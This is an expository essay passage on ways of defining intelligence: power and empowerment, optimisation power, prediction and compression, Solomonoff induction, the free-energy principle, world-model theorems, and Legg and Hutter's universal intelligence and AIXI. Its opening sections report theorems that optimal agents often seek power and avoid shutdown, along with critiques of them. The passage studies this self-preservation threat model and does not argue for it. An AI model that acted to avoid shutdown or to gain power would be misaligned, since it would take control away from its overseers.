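Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, so that state has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can go straight to either of two states and stay there, it will choose the better one, which gives 2/3 on average. With k such states to choose from, POWER is k/(k + 1).

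Their main results explain why optimal agents would often seek power. For example, an agent might face a fork where going left shuts it down permanently, and going right leads to two rooms, either of which it can stay in. Shutdown and the two rooms have rewards of 9, 5 and 1 in some order, and the agent maximizes its long-run average reward. Shutdown gets the 9 in two of the six possible orders, so going right is best in the other four.

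The general proof uses the same kind of swap. If the options on the right include a copy of those on the left, then for every reward function that favours left, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours right. So at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour right as favour left. Turner and colleagues conclude that, in many environments where shutdown is possible, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

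These theorems cover only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. "Most" also gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, whereas designers usually try to choose a good reward function, as Turner and colleagues point out. Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. Suppose a one-way road runs from village A to B to C, and a traveller can join it at A or B and settle in any village they reach. Joining at A leaves three villages available (a POWER of 3/4 for a very patient traveller), while joining at B leaves two (2/3). But A is the best village for only a third of goals, and for the rest, joining at B is quicker. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample with the same numbers.

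*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that theorems like these don't establish a strong enough version of the instrumental convergence thesis to show that AI would disempower humanity. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the thesis and thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. But Tarsney adds that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, whether the key to a library gives you more power than the key to a workshop depends on whether you want to read or build. This is a problem for defining intelligence in terms of power, which was appealing because it seemed not to depend on any particular goal.

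Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideally intelligent agent would seek power for its own sake as well as for reward. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to maximise reward across all computable environments, and Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions. They show that part of Self-AIXI's objective also appears in a formula for *variational empowerment*, an estimate of empowerment:

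variational empowerment = empowerment − prediction gap

The gap measures how far Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions is from the optimal policy. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and variational empowerment, an estimate of the agent's true empowerment, rises. This can happen while the agent's options stay the same. For example, if its true empowerment is 2 bits and the gap falls from 0.5 to 0, the estimate rises from 1.5 to 2. The result therefore seems to show that the estimate becomes accurate, not that the agent moves to places where it has more control.

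### Who chooses the goals?

POWER depends on the distribution of goals, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If every goal in the distribution were the goal of being shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest possible POWER. Someone has to choose the distribution, and a similar problem arises when defining intelligence requires choosing a distribution over environments.

When we treat all states equally, the result still depends on what we count as a state. Suppose the locked cell has a panel that can set ten lamps on or off in any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. The prisoner's POWER then rises from 1/2 to 1,024/1,025, almost the maximum, and their one-step empowerment rises from 0 to 10 bits, more than four times that of someone on an open square. We could ignore the lamps because they don't matter to us, but the cell might be ideal for a machine whose goal was to display certain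 patterns of light. If we chose the states or goals by what people care about, the definition would depend on humans again.

POWER also measures position, since it assumes that the agent acts optimally. In Turner and colleagues' lottery example, some policy would lead you to choose the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define another version, which uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example for this version has five possible final states. With rewards distributed as before, an agent that acts at random gets 1/2 on average, one that knows how to reach three of the states gets 3/4, and one that can reach all five gets 5/6.

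This version distinguishes good planners from bad ones when both are in the same place. It still scores the agent that knows three routes above a brilliant planner in an ordinary locked cell, who gets 1/2. As with survival and reward, the remedy is to compare agents across the same range of environments and goals, but then power would no longer be the purpose that defines intelligence.

### How small a target?

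Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure based on what an agent brings about instead of what it could do. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky ranks all possible outcomes by the agent's own preferences and asks how small a share of them are at least as good as the actual one:

optimisation power = log₂(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

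Suppose an agent is arranging eight books on a shelf and wants as many as possible in their correct alphabetical places. There are 40,320 possible orders. If the agent places every book correctly, only one order is at least as good, so its optimisation power is log₂ 40,320, or about 15.3 bits. If it leaves two books swapped, 29 orders are at least as good (28 with one swapped pair, and the perfect one), so its optimisation power is about 10.4 bits.

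This works for any goal that allows outcomes to be ranked. A vandal who wanted and achieved one particular jumbled order would also get 15.3 bits. The poor planner on the open square would get little credit for options it never used well. The measure therefore avoids two of the problems with empowerment, but it requires knowing what the agent wants. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses would represent 30 bits of optimisation if a mind had wanted exactly that sequence. In a later post, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky answers that we should attribute preferences to a system only if doing so helps us predict what it will do.

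The number of bits also depends on how we count outcomes. If each book could also be upside down, there would be 256 times as many possible arrangements. If the agent wanted every book upright, a perfect shelf would then get 23.3 bits, even if the books had been upright from the start. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which reviews several such measures, uses a default distribution that can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. Using that default would remove the 8 extra bits, but we would have to decide what counts as doing nothing.

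A reader of Yudkowsky's second post objected that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader had made a similar point about the first post: someone with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island might manage only a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as the number of bits in one domain. "Efficient" means dividing optimisation power by the resources used, so a billionaire gets less credit than a poor person for the same result, and a program gets little credit for finding the best order of books by trying all 40,320. "Cross-domain" excludes a machine that can only sort books. To apply the definition, we would have to decide which domains to include and how to compare an hour of thought with a tonne of steel.

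## Is intelligence the ability to predict?

Unlike power, skill at prediction doesn't depend much on where a system is. A brilliant planner in a locked cell has almost no power, but may still work out from the footsteps outside when the guard will come. Prediction also doesn't require feelings, offspring or any particular goal, so it is an easy criterion to apply to machines. Several philosophers and scientists think the purpose of minds is to predict, although they use prediction to explain different things.

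### Brains, organisms and language models

*Predictive processing* is mainly a theory of perception. The philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark developed it in the 2010s from an older idea that perceiving is a kind of unconscious guessing. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts the signals it will get from the senses and uses any errors to correct its picture of the world. For example, the inside of a hollow mask usually looks like a face that sticks out, because the brain strongly expects faces to stick out. The theory also covers movement. When you reach for a cup, your brain predicts the feeling of your hand touching it, and your arm moves until the prediction comes true.

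The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses prediction to explain much more than intelligence. According to his *free-energy principle*, anything that keeps itself in existence, from a cell to a person, behaves as if it were trying to avoid observations it finds surprising. For example, being out of water is a very surprising state for a fish, and the fish will soon die unless it gets back in.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that prediction explains intelligence. Poggio Lab, an MIT group that interviewed him, summarises his view as "substrate-independent prediction," a property found in everything from the first self-replicating molecules to modern AI. In *What Is Intelligence?*, Agüera y Arcas (2025) writes that nobody expected real AI to come from training an excellent next-word predictor, but that this seemed to happen in 2021 with LaMDA, one of Google's language models.

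Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) describes an experiment that Blaise Agüera y Arcas presented in support of his view of life. It began with random bytes in a programming language with only eight basic instructions. After a few million interactions, self-copying programs appeared and became more complex. This is good evidence that reproduction can arise from disorder, but it isn't clearly evidence about prediction, since a program can copy itself without predicting anything. The article also reports that he views intelligence as the ability to predict *and influence* the future, which adds something like power to the definition.

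The language models are better evidence. To see why predicting words might require intelligence, we need a way to score predictions.

### Scoring a prediction

Suppose a predictor gave probability p to what actually happened. A standard score charges it

cost = −log₂ p bits

A predictor's loss depends on the probability it gave to what actually happened. The loss is zero if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 1/2, and 2 bits if it was 1/4. If the probability was 0, the loss is infinite.

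Here are the costs for three predictors of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time:

| Probability given to heads | Cost when it lands heads | Cost when it lands tails | Average cost per toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (knows nothing about the coin) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% (knows the bias) | 0.15 bits | 3.32 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 99% (overconfident) | 0.01 bits | 6.64 bits | 0.68 bits |

The predictor that uses the true bias averages 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. No other probability gives a lower average, so this scoring method rewards a predictor for reporting its actual uncertainty as well as for having more information.

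Being able to multiply helps a text predictor. After "17 × 24 =", a predictor that treats all three-digit strings as equally likely needs about 10 bits to encode "408", while one that can multiply needs almost none. Text is about nearly everything, so arithmetic, chemistry and an understanding of people's motives can all reduce the number of bits a predictor needs.

### Why good prediction is good compression

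The costs are in bits because they are also the lengths of computer files. Suppose we want to store a long record of tosses of the 90% coin. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes one bit per toss. We can save space by taking the tosses in pairs and giving shorter codes to more probable pairs:

| Pair | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 81% | 0 |
| Heads, tails | 9% | 10 |
| Tails, heads | 9% | 110 |
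| Tails, tails | 1% | 111 |

No code is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where each one ends. The average length is 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 3, or 1.29 bits per pair, which is about 0.65 bits per toss. Coding longer groups of tosses brings this closer to 0.47 bits, the average log loss of the predictor that knows the bias. Arithmetic coding can use any predictor to compress data, and the file it produces is at most about two bits longer than the predictor's total log loss in bits.

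We can also turn a code into predictions by treating a code of L bits as a prediction with probability 2⁻ᴸ. The four codes in the table then imply probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. These aren't quite the right probabilities, so the code isn't quite the shortest possible. We can therefore turn any good predictor into a good compressor, and vice versa.

Legg and Hutter reported in 2007 that the best programs could compress English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people could in effect manage about 1 bit because they also used general knowledge and followed the argument. But predicting English is a human task. An alien physicist with no knowledge of humans would do badly at it, just as a perfect predictor of children's homework would have to predict the children's mistakes. A definition of intelligence as prediction can therefore still depend on humans, through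 the choice of what to predict. One way to avoid this is to include every pattern that a computer could produce.

### The shortest program

A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed table of rules. Different tables give different machines, such as one that adds and one that sorts. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine, called a *universal Turing machine*, could imitate any other if its tape began with a description of that machine. Similarly, a laptop can run a calculator or a chess program without any change to its hardware.

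A program for such a machine is a string of 0s and 1s, so we can measure its length in bits. The universal machine that we choose for this purpose is the *reference machine*, U. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = the smallest length(p) for which U(p) = x

A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity because a short program can print 0 in a loop. The first trillion binary digits of pi have low complexity too. Most strings, however, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,000 can be compressed by more than 10 bits.

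K depends on the reference machine, but only to a limited extent. If we switch from U to another universal machine, we can write a program q that makes the new machine imitate U. The new machine can then print anything that U prints with a program p by running q followed by p, so no string's complexity rises by more than the length of q. If q is 1,000 bits long, this hardly matters for a string whose complexity is a billion bits, but it could matter a great deal for one whose complexity is 20 bits.

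No computer can calculate K for every string. Suppose a program of 10,000 bits could do it. With a few more instructions, it could go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is over a million bits. The extended program would still be far shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the original program can't exist. We can still find upper limits for K, because a string's complexity is at most the length of any program that prints it.

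### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used these ideas to describe a predictor for any sequence at all. *Solomonoff induction* has four steps:

1. Consider every program for the reference machine as a possible explanation of what we are observing.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the observations so far.
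4. Let the remaining programs vote on what comes next, in proportion to their weights.

The weights come from imagining that we write programs by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The chance of producing a particular 20-bit program in this way is 2⁻²⁰. The total weight of the programs that fit the observations x is then

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

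and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1.

Legg and Hutter use a typical IQ-test question to show why we might favour short programs. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, because the kth number is 2k. But the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. If the first rule takes 20 bits to write as a program and the second takes 50, Solomonoff's predictor gives the first 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as much weight. If the next number is 58, the first rule's weight falls to zero.

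Suppose our observations come from some process that a computer could simulate, possibly a random one like the coin, and the shortest description of that process takes K bits. The correct probabilities then have a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ in the predictor's vote, so the predictor gives whatever happens at least about 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that someone who knew the process would give it. If we measure loss as −log₂ of that probability, the predictor's loss is at most about K bits larger. If K is 100 for the 90% coin, someone who knows the bias has an average loss of about 4,690 bits over 10,000 tosses, and Solomonoff's predictor has one of at most about 4,790. The limit of about 100 extra bits stays the same however many tosses there are.

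No computer can carry out this procedure, because some programs run forever without printing anything more, and there is no general way to identify them. It is still useful as an ideal. Without mentioning humans, we could define a system's intelligence by how well it predicts all computable sequences, with simple ones counting for more. People would still have to choose the reference machine. Such a definition would also inspire tests made of sequence puzzles, such as the C-test.

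### The dark room

If minds are for prediction, it seems they should look for places where prediction is easy. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprise would go into a dark, quiet room and stay there, because few places are more predictable, but people and animals don't do this.

The objection applies more to prediction as an aim than as a measure of intelligence. An agent that can choose what it observes can improve its score by choosing something predictable, but that preference gives it no advantage when every agent has to predict the same varied sequences. Someone who defines intelligence as predictive ability could therefore accept that people don't aim at predictability. But they could no longer claim that prediction is the purpose of human cognition, which was the reason for defining intelligence that way.

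Friston does treat avoiding surprise as something like an aim. In his theory, the surprise of an observation o is −log₂ p(o), where p comes from the organism's own model of the world. This is the same as a predictor's cost. Surprise can be hard to calculate because an observation may have a great many possible causes, so Friston proposes that organisms minimise a quantity called *free energy*:

free energy = −log₂ p(o) + D

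D measures how far the organism's beliefs about the cause are from the best conclusion its model allows. D is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprise.

A rabbit hears a rustle in the bushes. In its model, the cause is wind 90% of the time and a fox 10% of the time. Wind produces a rustle with probability 0.2, and a fox does so with probability 0.8. The probability of a rustle is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the surprise of hearing one is 1.94 bits. If the rabbit still believes that the chance of a fox is 10%, its free energy is 2.12 bits. If it raises this to 31%, the correct probability given the rustle, its free energy falls to 1.94 bits. Changing its beliefs can't reduce free energy any further, but the rabbit can avoid hearing more rustles by going underground. The theory therefore uses free energy to explain both perception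 and action.

In 2012 Friston, Chris Thornton and Clark replied to the dark-room objection by pointing out that surprise depends on what an organism expects. Animals expect to be fed and active, so a dark room soon becomes surprising. For example, if an animal's model gives a 95% chance of eating on any day, the animal's surprise is 0.07 bits on a day with food and 4.3 bits on a day without it. Over a week without food in the dark, the total is about 30 bits.

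This reply explains why animals leave the room, but it changes the meaning of "expect" to something very similar to "desire". A starving animal that has found no food for a week has excellent evidence that it won't find any tomorrow. An ordinary predictor would learn this and stop being surprised. For Friston's reply to work, the animal has to keep "expecting" food whatever the evidence suggests, and act to make the expectation come true.

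The reply therefore seems to reintroduce survival. Animals have these fixed expectations because ancestors that "expected" food and warmth were more likely to survive. A machine has no such ancestors, so its designers would have to supply the expectations. They could build one that expects sorted parcels, or one that expects darkness and stays in the dark room. Defenders of the theory add that organisms also act to reduce their uncertainty, so they would explore the house before settling down. That makes the account more realistic, but once an agent had explored the house, only its fixed expectations could give it a reason to leave.

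### More than a spectator

Legg and Hutter object to measuring intelligence by prediction alone because succeeding in the world takes more than being an "insightful spectator." An agent has to predict the effects of its own actions, and a spectator may not learn to do this. Someone who has only watched a barometer can learn to predict storms well from a falling needle, but may not know whether pushing the needle down would cause one.

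Good prediction doesn't guarantee intelligent action. A beginner who has just learned the rules of chess can predict exactly what position any move will produce, but will still lose to a good player because they can't use those predictions to choose good moves.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent action doesn't require prediction, because an agent can keep looking at the world instead of maintaining a model of it. Ashby, who built the homeostat, had claimed the opposite with Roger Conant in 1970, in a theorem supposed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the "model" in that theorem could be a rule that takes the same action in every situation, and they prove a stronger result.

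Their theorem is about an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, P. The proof assumes that:

- these probabilities never change, and the agent always has at least two actions to choose from;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- it can see the whole state of the environment;
- it doesn't choose its actions at random.

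A goal is a series of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher," or a choice between several such series. The number of steps in the longest series is the goal's *depth*. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's *failure rate*.

The theorem states that, for any n greater than 1, we can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability just from the actions the agent would choose for different goals. The error is limited by

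|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes. For an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the estimate of this probability is within 0.097 of the true value at a depth of 51, and within 0.022 at a depth of 1,001. At the greater depth, the estimate is within 0.065 even if the agent's failure rate is 90%. An agent that can pursue long goals must therefore contain accurate information about how its environment works, whatever its design.

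The proof relies on giving the agent a choice. We might ask a robot to push the door ten times, closing it after each success. The robot can either press a green button first and then have the door open at most r times, or press a red button first and then have it open more than r times. Red is better when r is 2, with a 62% chance of success, and green is better when r is 3, with a 65% chance. A robot that chooses well will switch from red to green when r reaches 3, so we can infer that the door opens on roughly three pushes in ten.

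Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. To choose between pushing and pulling the door, such an agent needs to know which is more likely to work, but not whether pushing works 30% or 90% of the time. Brooks may therefore be right about agents with very short-term goals. Theories like Friston's assume that agents have models of the world. The theorem gives these theories some support because it derives the model from what an agent can do.

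### How much the theorem proves

The theorem makes a demanding assumption, that an agent is competent at every goal up to some depth. Richens and colleagues tested what happens without it by training agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but as the agents mastered deeper goals, the average error in the models recovered from them still fell at about the rate in the theorem.

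*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that real agents know only parts of their environments well. It proves that, for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent that bases its actions only on its goal and the current state will fail more often than that on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. This doesn't directly apply to agents that remember what they have done, as people do. But the paper also shows that an agent that does well on a small set of goals about one transition must have accurate information about that transition, whatever it gets wrong elsewhere. This seems closer to ordinary competence, since a taxi driver can know a city's traffic extremely well and still be mistaken about how the engine works.

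*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions, so the theorem also covers agents that act partly at random or can't see everything. The failure rate then has to be below one half. An agent that chose between the red and green buttons by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

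Cifuentes points out a strange consequence of this extension. The theorem implies that an agent must know how the states are connected, even if they all look the same to it. This is because the goals refer to the real states, so the agent can achieve a goal without finding out that it has. It only needs intelligence to decide at the start which of two outcomes is more likely, and after its first action it can move at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, the result would no longer hold.

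This is also a reason for caution about the original theorem. Its goals are very similar to bets on the value of P, so it isn't surprising that an agent needs to know P to do well at them. An agent might do most of the things we care about, such as cooking or writing software, with a much rougher model. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent's model is accurate about rare events. If something happens with probability 0.001, an agent with a depth of 51 and a failure rate of 10% could have an error of nearly 0.007, about seven times the true probability. And the theorem assumes that an agent can always get back to any state, which rules out irreversible events such as dying or breaking a vase.

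Richens and colleagues note that the theorem shows only that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A giant table that listed the right action for every goal and history would also encode one. The table of memorised chess moves raises the same difficulty.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to exclude such tables by measuring compression instead of success at goals. Choi defines a system's *intelligence density* as

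log₂ N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs it can produce and C is the length of its description in bits. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help us write a shorter program for the other. A table of all the products of single-digit numbers has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, which gives a density of about 0.01. Extending it to 10,000 entries reduces the density to about 0.0002. A short program that multiplies can handle numbers of any length, so its density grows without limit as the numbers get longer. Choi says that the program knows multiplication, while the table has only memorised some of it.

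This explains well what is wrong with the table, but it does not work as a measure of intelligence, because a program that repeats whatever we type also has a very short description and an unlimited number of independent outputs. Choi could reply that density is always relative to a domain with its own standard of correctness, so this program has a high density only in the domain of copying. But then we need to choose the domains, and copying is as good a domain as any unless we have a reason to prefer harder or more varied ones.

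Prediction handles this problem better than survival, happiness or power, because Solomonoff's weights cover every computable pattern without anyone having to list the ones that matter. But prediction doesn't include action, so Legg and Hutter add it by keeping the weights and replacing the sequences with environments, in which an agent's observations depend on its actions.

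## Can success across all computable environments define general intelligence?

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote of "the faculty of adapting oneself to circumstances." Others mentioned solving new problems or achieving whatever one wants in life. In all ten definitions, someone interacts with an environment and succeeds or fails at some goal. Most also emphasise learning, which implies that the person doesn't fully know the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter combined these features by describing intelligence as how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

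Legg and Hutter's informal definition leaves out reasoning, planning and the other abilities that psychologists often list. They treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities, and allow that an agent could succeed through abilities that people lack. To express the definition mathematically, they had to define success, choose a range of environments and decide how much weight to give each one.

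### Actions, observations and rewards

The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. This repeats to produce a history, o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂ and so on. The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history. The environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward. Since the environment determines the rewards, it also determines the task.

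One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best guess is two heads, which is right 81% of the time. These are two different environments, and an agent that keeps track of the results can do well in both.

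Judging which of two agents has done better over time is harder. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. Another explores for 80 rounds, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1 in every round. The first agent is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second is ahead by 936 to 900 after 1,000 rounds.

Researchers usually settle this with a discount factor, but any particular factor limits how far ahead it is worth looking. With γ = 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. Legg and Hutter instead include only environments whose rewards are never negative and never add up to more than 1. The score of agent π in environment μ is then its expected total reward:

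V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

An environment can give most of its reward early if speed matters, or late if patience matters. Critics objected that the real universe has no limit on total reward. Legg and Hutter replied that reward is an interpretation of what happens in the universe, so the limit applies to the interpretation and not to physics.

### Which environments count, and how much

The measure includes every environment of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those that involve chance, as long as a computer can calculate the probabilities. Legg and Hutter argue that this is the largest reasonable range. Without the restriction, most environments would have no structure for an agent to learn, and nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them. They add that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

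There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter use the weights from Solomonoff's predictor, which give an environment μ a weight of 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest description. No description is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to no more than 1.

They use a story about twenty $10 notes to explain why simplicity should matter. A stranger points to each note and asks, "Yes or no?" You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. After twelve rounds the intelligent answer is clearly yes, but unknown to you, the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. The world in which yes always wins is simpler than the one with an exception in round 13, so it has more weight, and the person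 who says yes gets the higher score overall.

These weights also address an objection from Goldfeder and colleagues, who gave the No Free Lunch theorem as one reason to reject any definition that covers everything computable. The theorem applies when all possible problems count equally, as when every rule for the last 24 mushrooms was equally likely. Under these weights, "mushrooms with spotted caps are poisonous" counts more than a list of 1,024 unrelated answers because its description is much shorter, so agents that learn from patterns have an advantage.

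A complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Although it is easy, it has a low weight because it takes many bits to describe.

### The formula

Universal intelligence is the total of an agent's weighted scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.
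- π is the agent.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1.
- μ is one of these environments.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, measured on a chosen reference machine.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. A specialist is perfect in the most complex one and useless in the others, while a generalist has some success in all three:

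| Environment | Weight | Specialist's score | Specialist's weighted score | Generalist's score | Generalist's weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.0375 |
| 10 bits | about 0.001 | 1 | about 0.001 | 0.1 | about 0.0001 |
| Total | | | about 0.001 | | about 0.238 |

The generalist easily outscores the first specialist, as it should. But a different specialist, perfect in the 2-bit environment and useless in the other two, would score 0.25 and beat the generalist. An agent therefore gains more by succeeding in simple environments, and breadth raises its score only because there are so many environments to succeed in.

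Samuel Alexander criticises this feature in *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019). Alexander writes that an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. "Almost completely" may be too strong, because there are so many complex environments that their tiny weights can add up to a noticeable share. But any particular complex task counts for practically nothing. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. Driving and practising law would also add practically nothing, so an agent gets credit for the abilities behind these skills only if they also help it elsewhere.

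### From random moves to AIXI

Legg and Hutter check the formula by ranking some agents. An agent that acts at random scores very low, but above zero because some environments reward any action. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, also scores very low because it can only play chess. If the rules changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

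A very basic learner does better than either. It keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It chooses the best action in its table 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. This lets it benefit from at least some of the structure in many environments.

The basic learner fails in an environment that rewards the agent only for doing something different from last time, because it doesn't take its previous action into account. An agent that remembers the last two rounds can learn to alternate. But this agent is still short-sighted, which matters in another environment, where a child at the bottom of a playground slide can rest or climb. Resting gives a reward of 1/32 in the first round and 1/64 in the second. Climbing gives nothing in the first round, but the child can then slide down for a reward of 1/4 in the second. The total reward for climbing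 is more than five times as large, but only an agent that looks two rounds ahead will deliberately choose it. Legg and Hutter conclude that more memory and more foresight both raise Υ.

This ranking matches most people's judgment, which is some evidence for the definition. This evidence is limited because Legg and Hutter argue for the ranking in general terms without calculating any scores, and they acknowledge that comparing more complex agents this way is usually difficult.

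The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years before the measure. At each step, AIXI:

1. considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far;
2. gives each one a probability based on its simplicity and on how well it predicted that history;
3. works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action, averaged over these environments;
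4. takes the first action of the best course, observes the result and starts again.

For example, suppose AIXI has ten pulls left on a machine with two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.05. The right lever gives either nothing every time, which takes 4 bits to describe, or 0.1 every time, which takes 6 bits. The weights of these two possibilities are therefore 1/16 and 1/64, which normalize to probabilities of 80% and 20%. With one pull left, AIXI would choose the left lever, since the right would give only 0.02 on average. With ten pulls left, the left lever would give 0.5 in total, but trying the right lever once and then using the better one gives an expected total of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.45, or 0.56. AIXI therefore tries the right lever first. It doesn't need a separate instruction to explore, because the information it gains increases its expected reward.

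*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, points out that AIXI doesn't get the highest reward in every environment, but no other agent has a higher weighted average (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). This is true by construction, since AIXI uses the same weights as the measure. No computer can run AIXI, because no computer can calculate K for every environment. AIXI's score is therefore an upper limit that real agents can only approach.

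### A table with all the answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. It would seem intelligent, but Block thought it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. An agent could look up its actions in a similar table, and it would get the same Υ score as an agent that chose the same actions by reasoning.

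Legg and Hutter accept this. They write that they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. They give a similar answer to John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. They think Υ will reflect understanding if it affects performance in some environment, and that understanding makes no practical difference if it never does.

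The table of chess moves failed because it covered only one game, but a larger table could do well across the whole range of environments. The total reward in each environment is at most 1, and the weights add up to at most 1. We can pick a finite number of environments that have all but 0.01 of the total weight, and then a number of rounds within which AIXI receives all but 0.01 of its expected reward in each. A finite table of AIXI's actions for every history up to that length would score within 0.02 of AIXI. Nobody has a method for compiling this table, but by this definition it would be almost as intelligent as anything could be.

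Whether this is a flaw depends on why we want the definition. Someone deciding what work to give a machine needs to know what it will achieve, and this table would achieve a great deal. But someone who shares McCarthy's interest in mechanisms will attribute the intelligence to whatever compiled the table.

### Unlimited time to think

Several of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected require an agent to use limited time and memory well, but their measure Υ does not. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, object that an actual agent designed to maximise Υ "would compute forever, never taking any action at all."

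Legg and Hutter reply that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They also argue that if limits on computing are an unavoidable part of reality, the definition doesn't need to include them. Υ does measure efficiency with data, because an agent that learns from fewer rounds collects more reward.

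They are right about the rat, but in their point about unavoidable limits they overlook how long an agent takes to act. In their framework the environment always waits for the agent's next action, so a program that took a thousand years over each move would score as well as one that made the same moves in a second. The slower program would lose every real chess game on time and could never drive a car.

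The computer scientist Stuart Russell suggested a way to deal with this in the 1990s, which he called bounded optimality. The agent's program runs for a fixed time at each step, such as a hundredth of a second, on a particular kind of computer. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, it has to take a default one. Orseau and Ring show how to combine this with universal intelligence. But someone has to choose the time limit and the computer, and a different choice could change which agent performs best.

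### Agents with goals of their own

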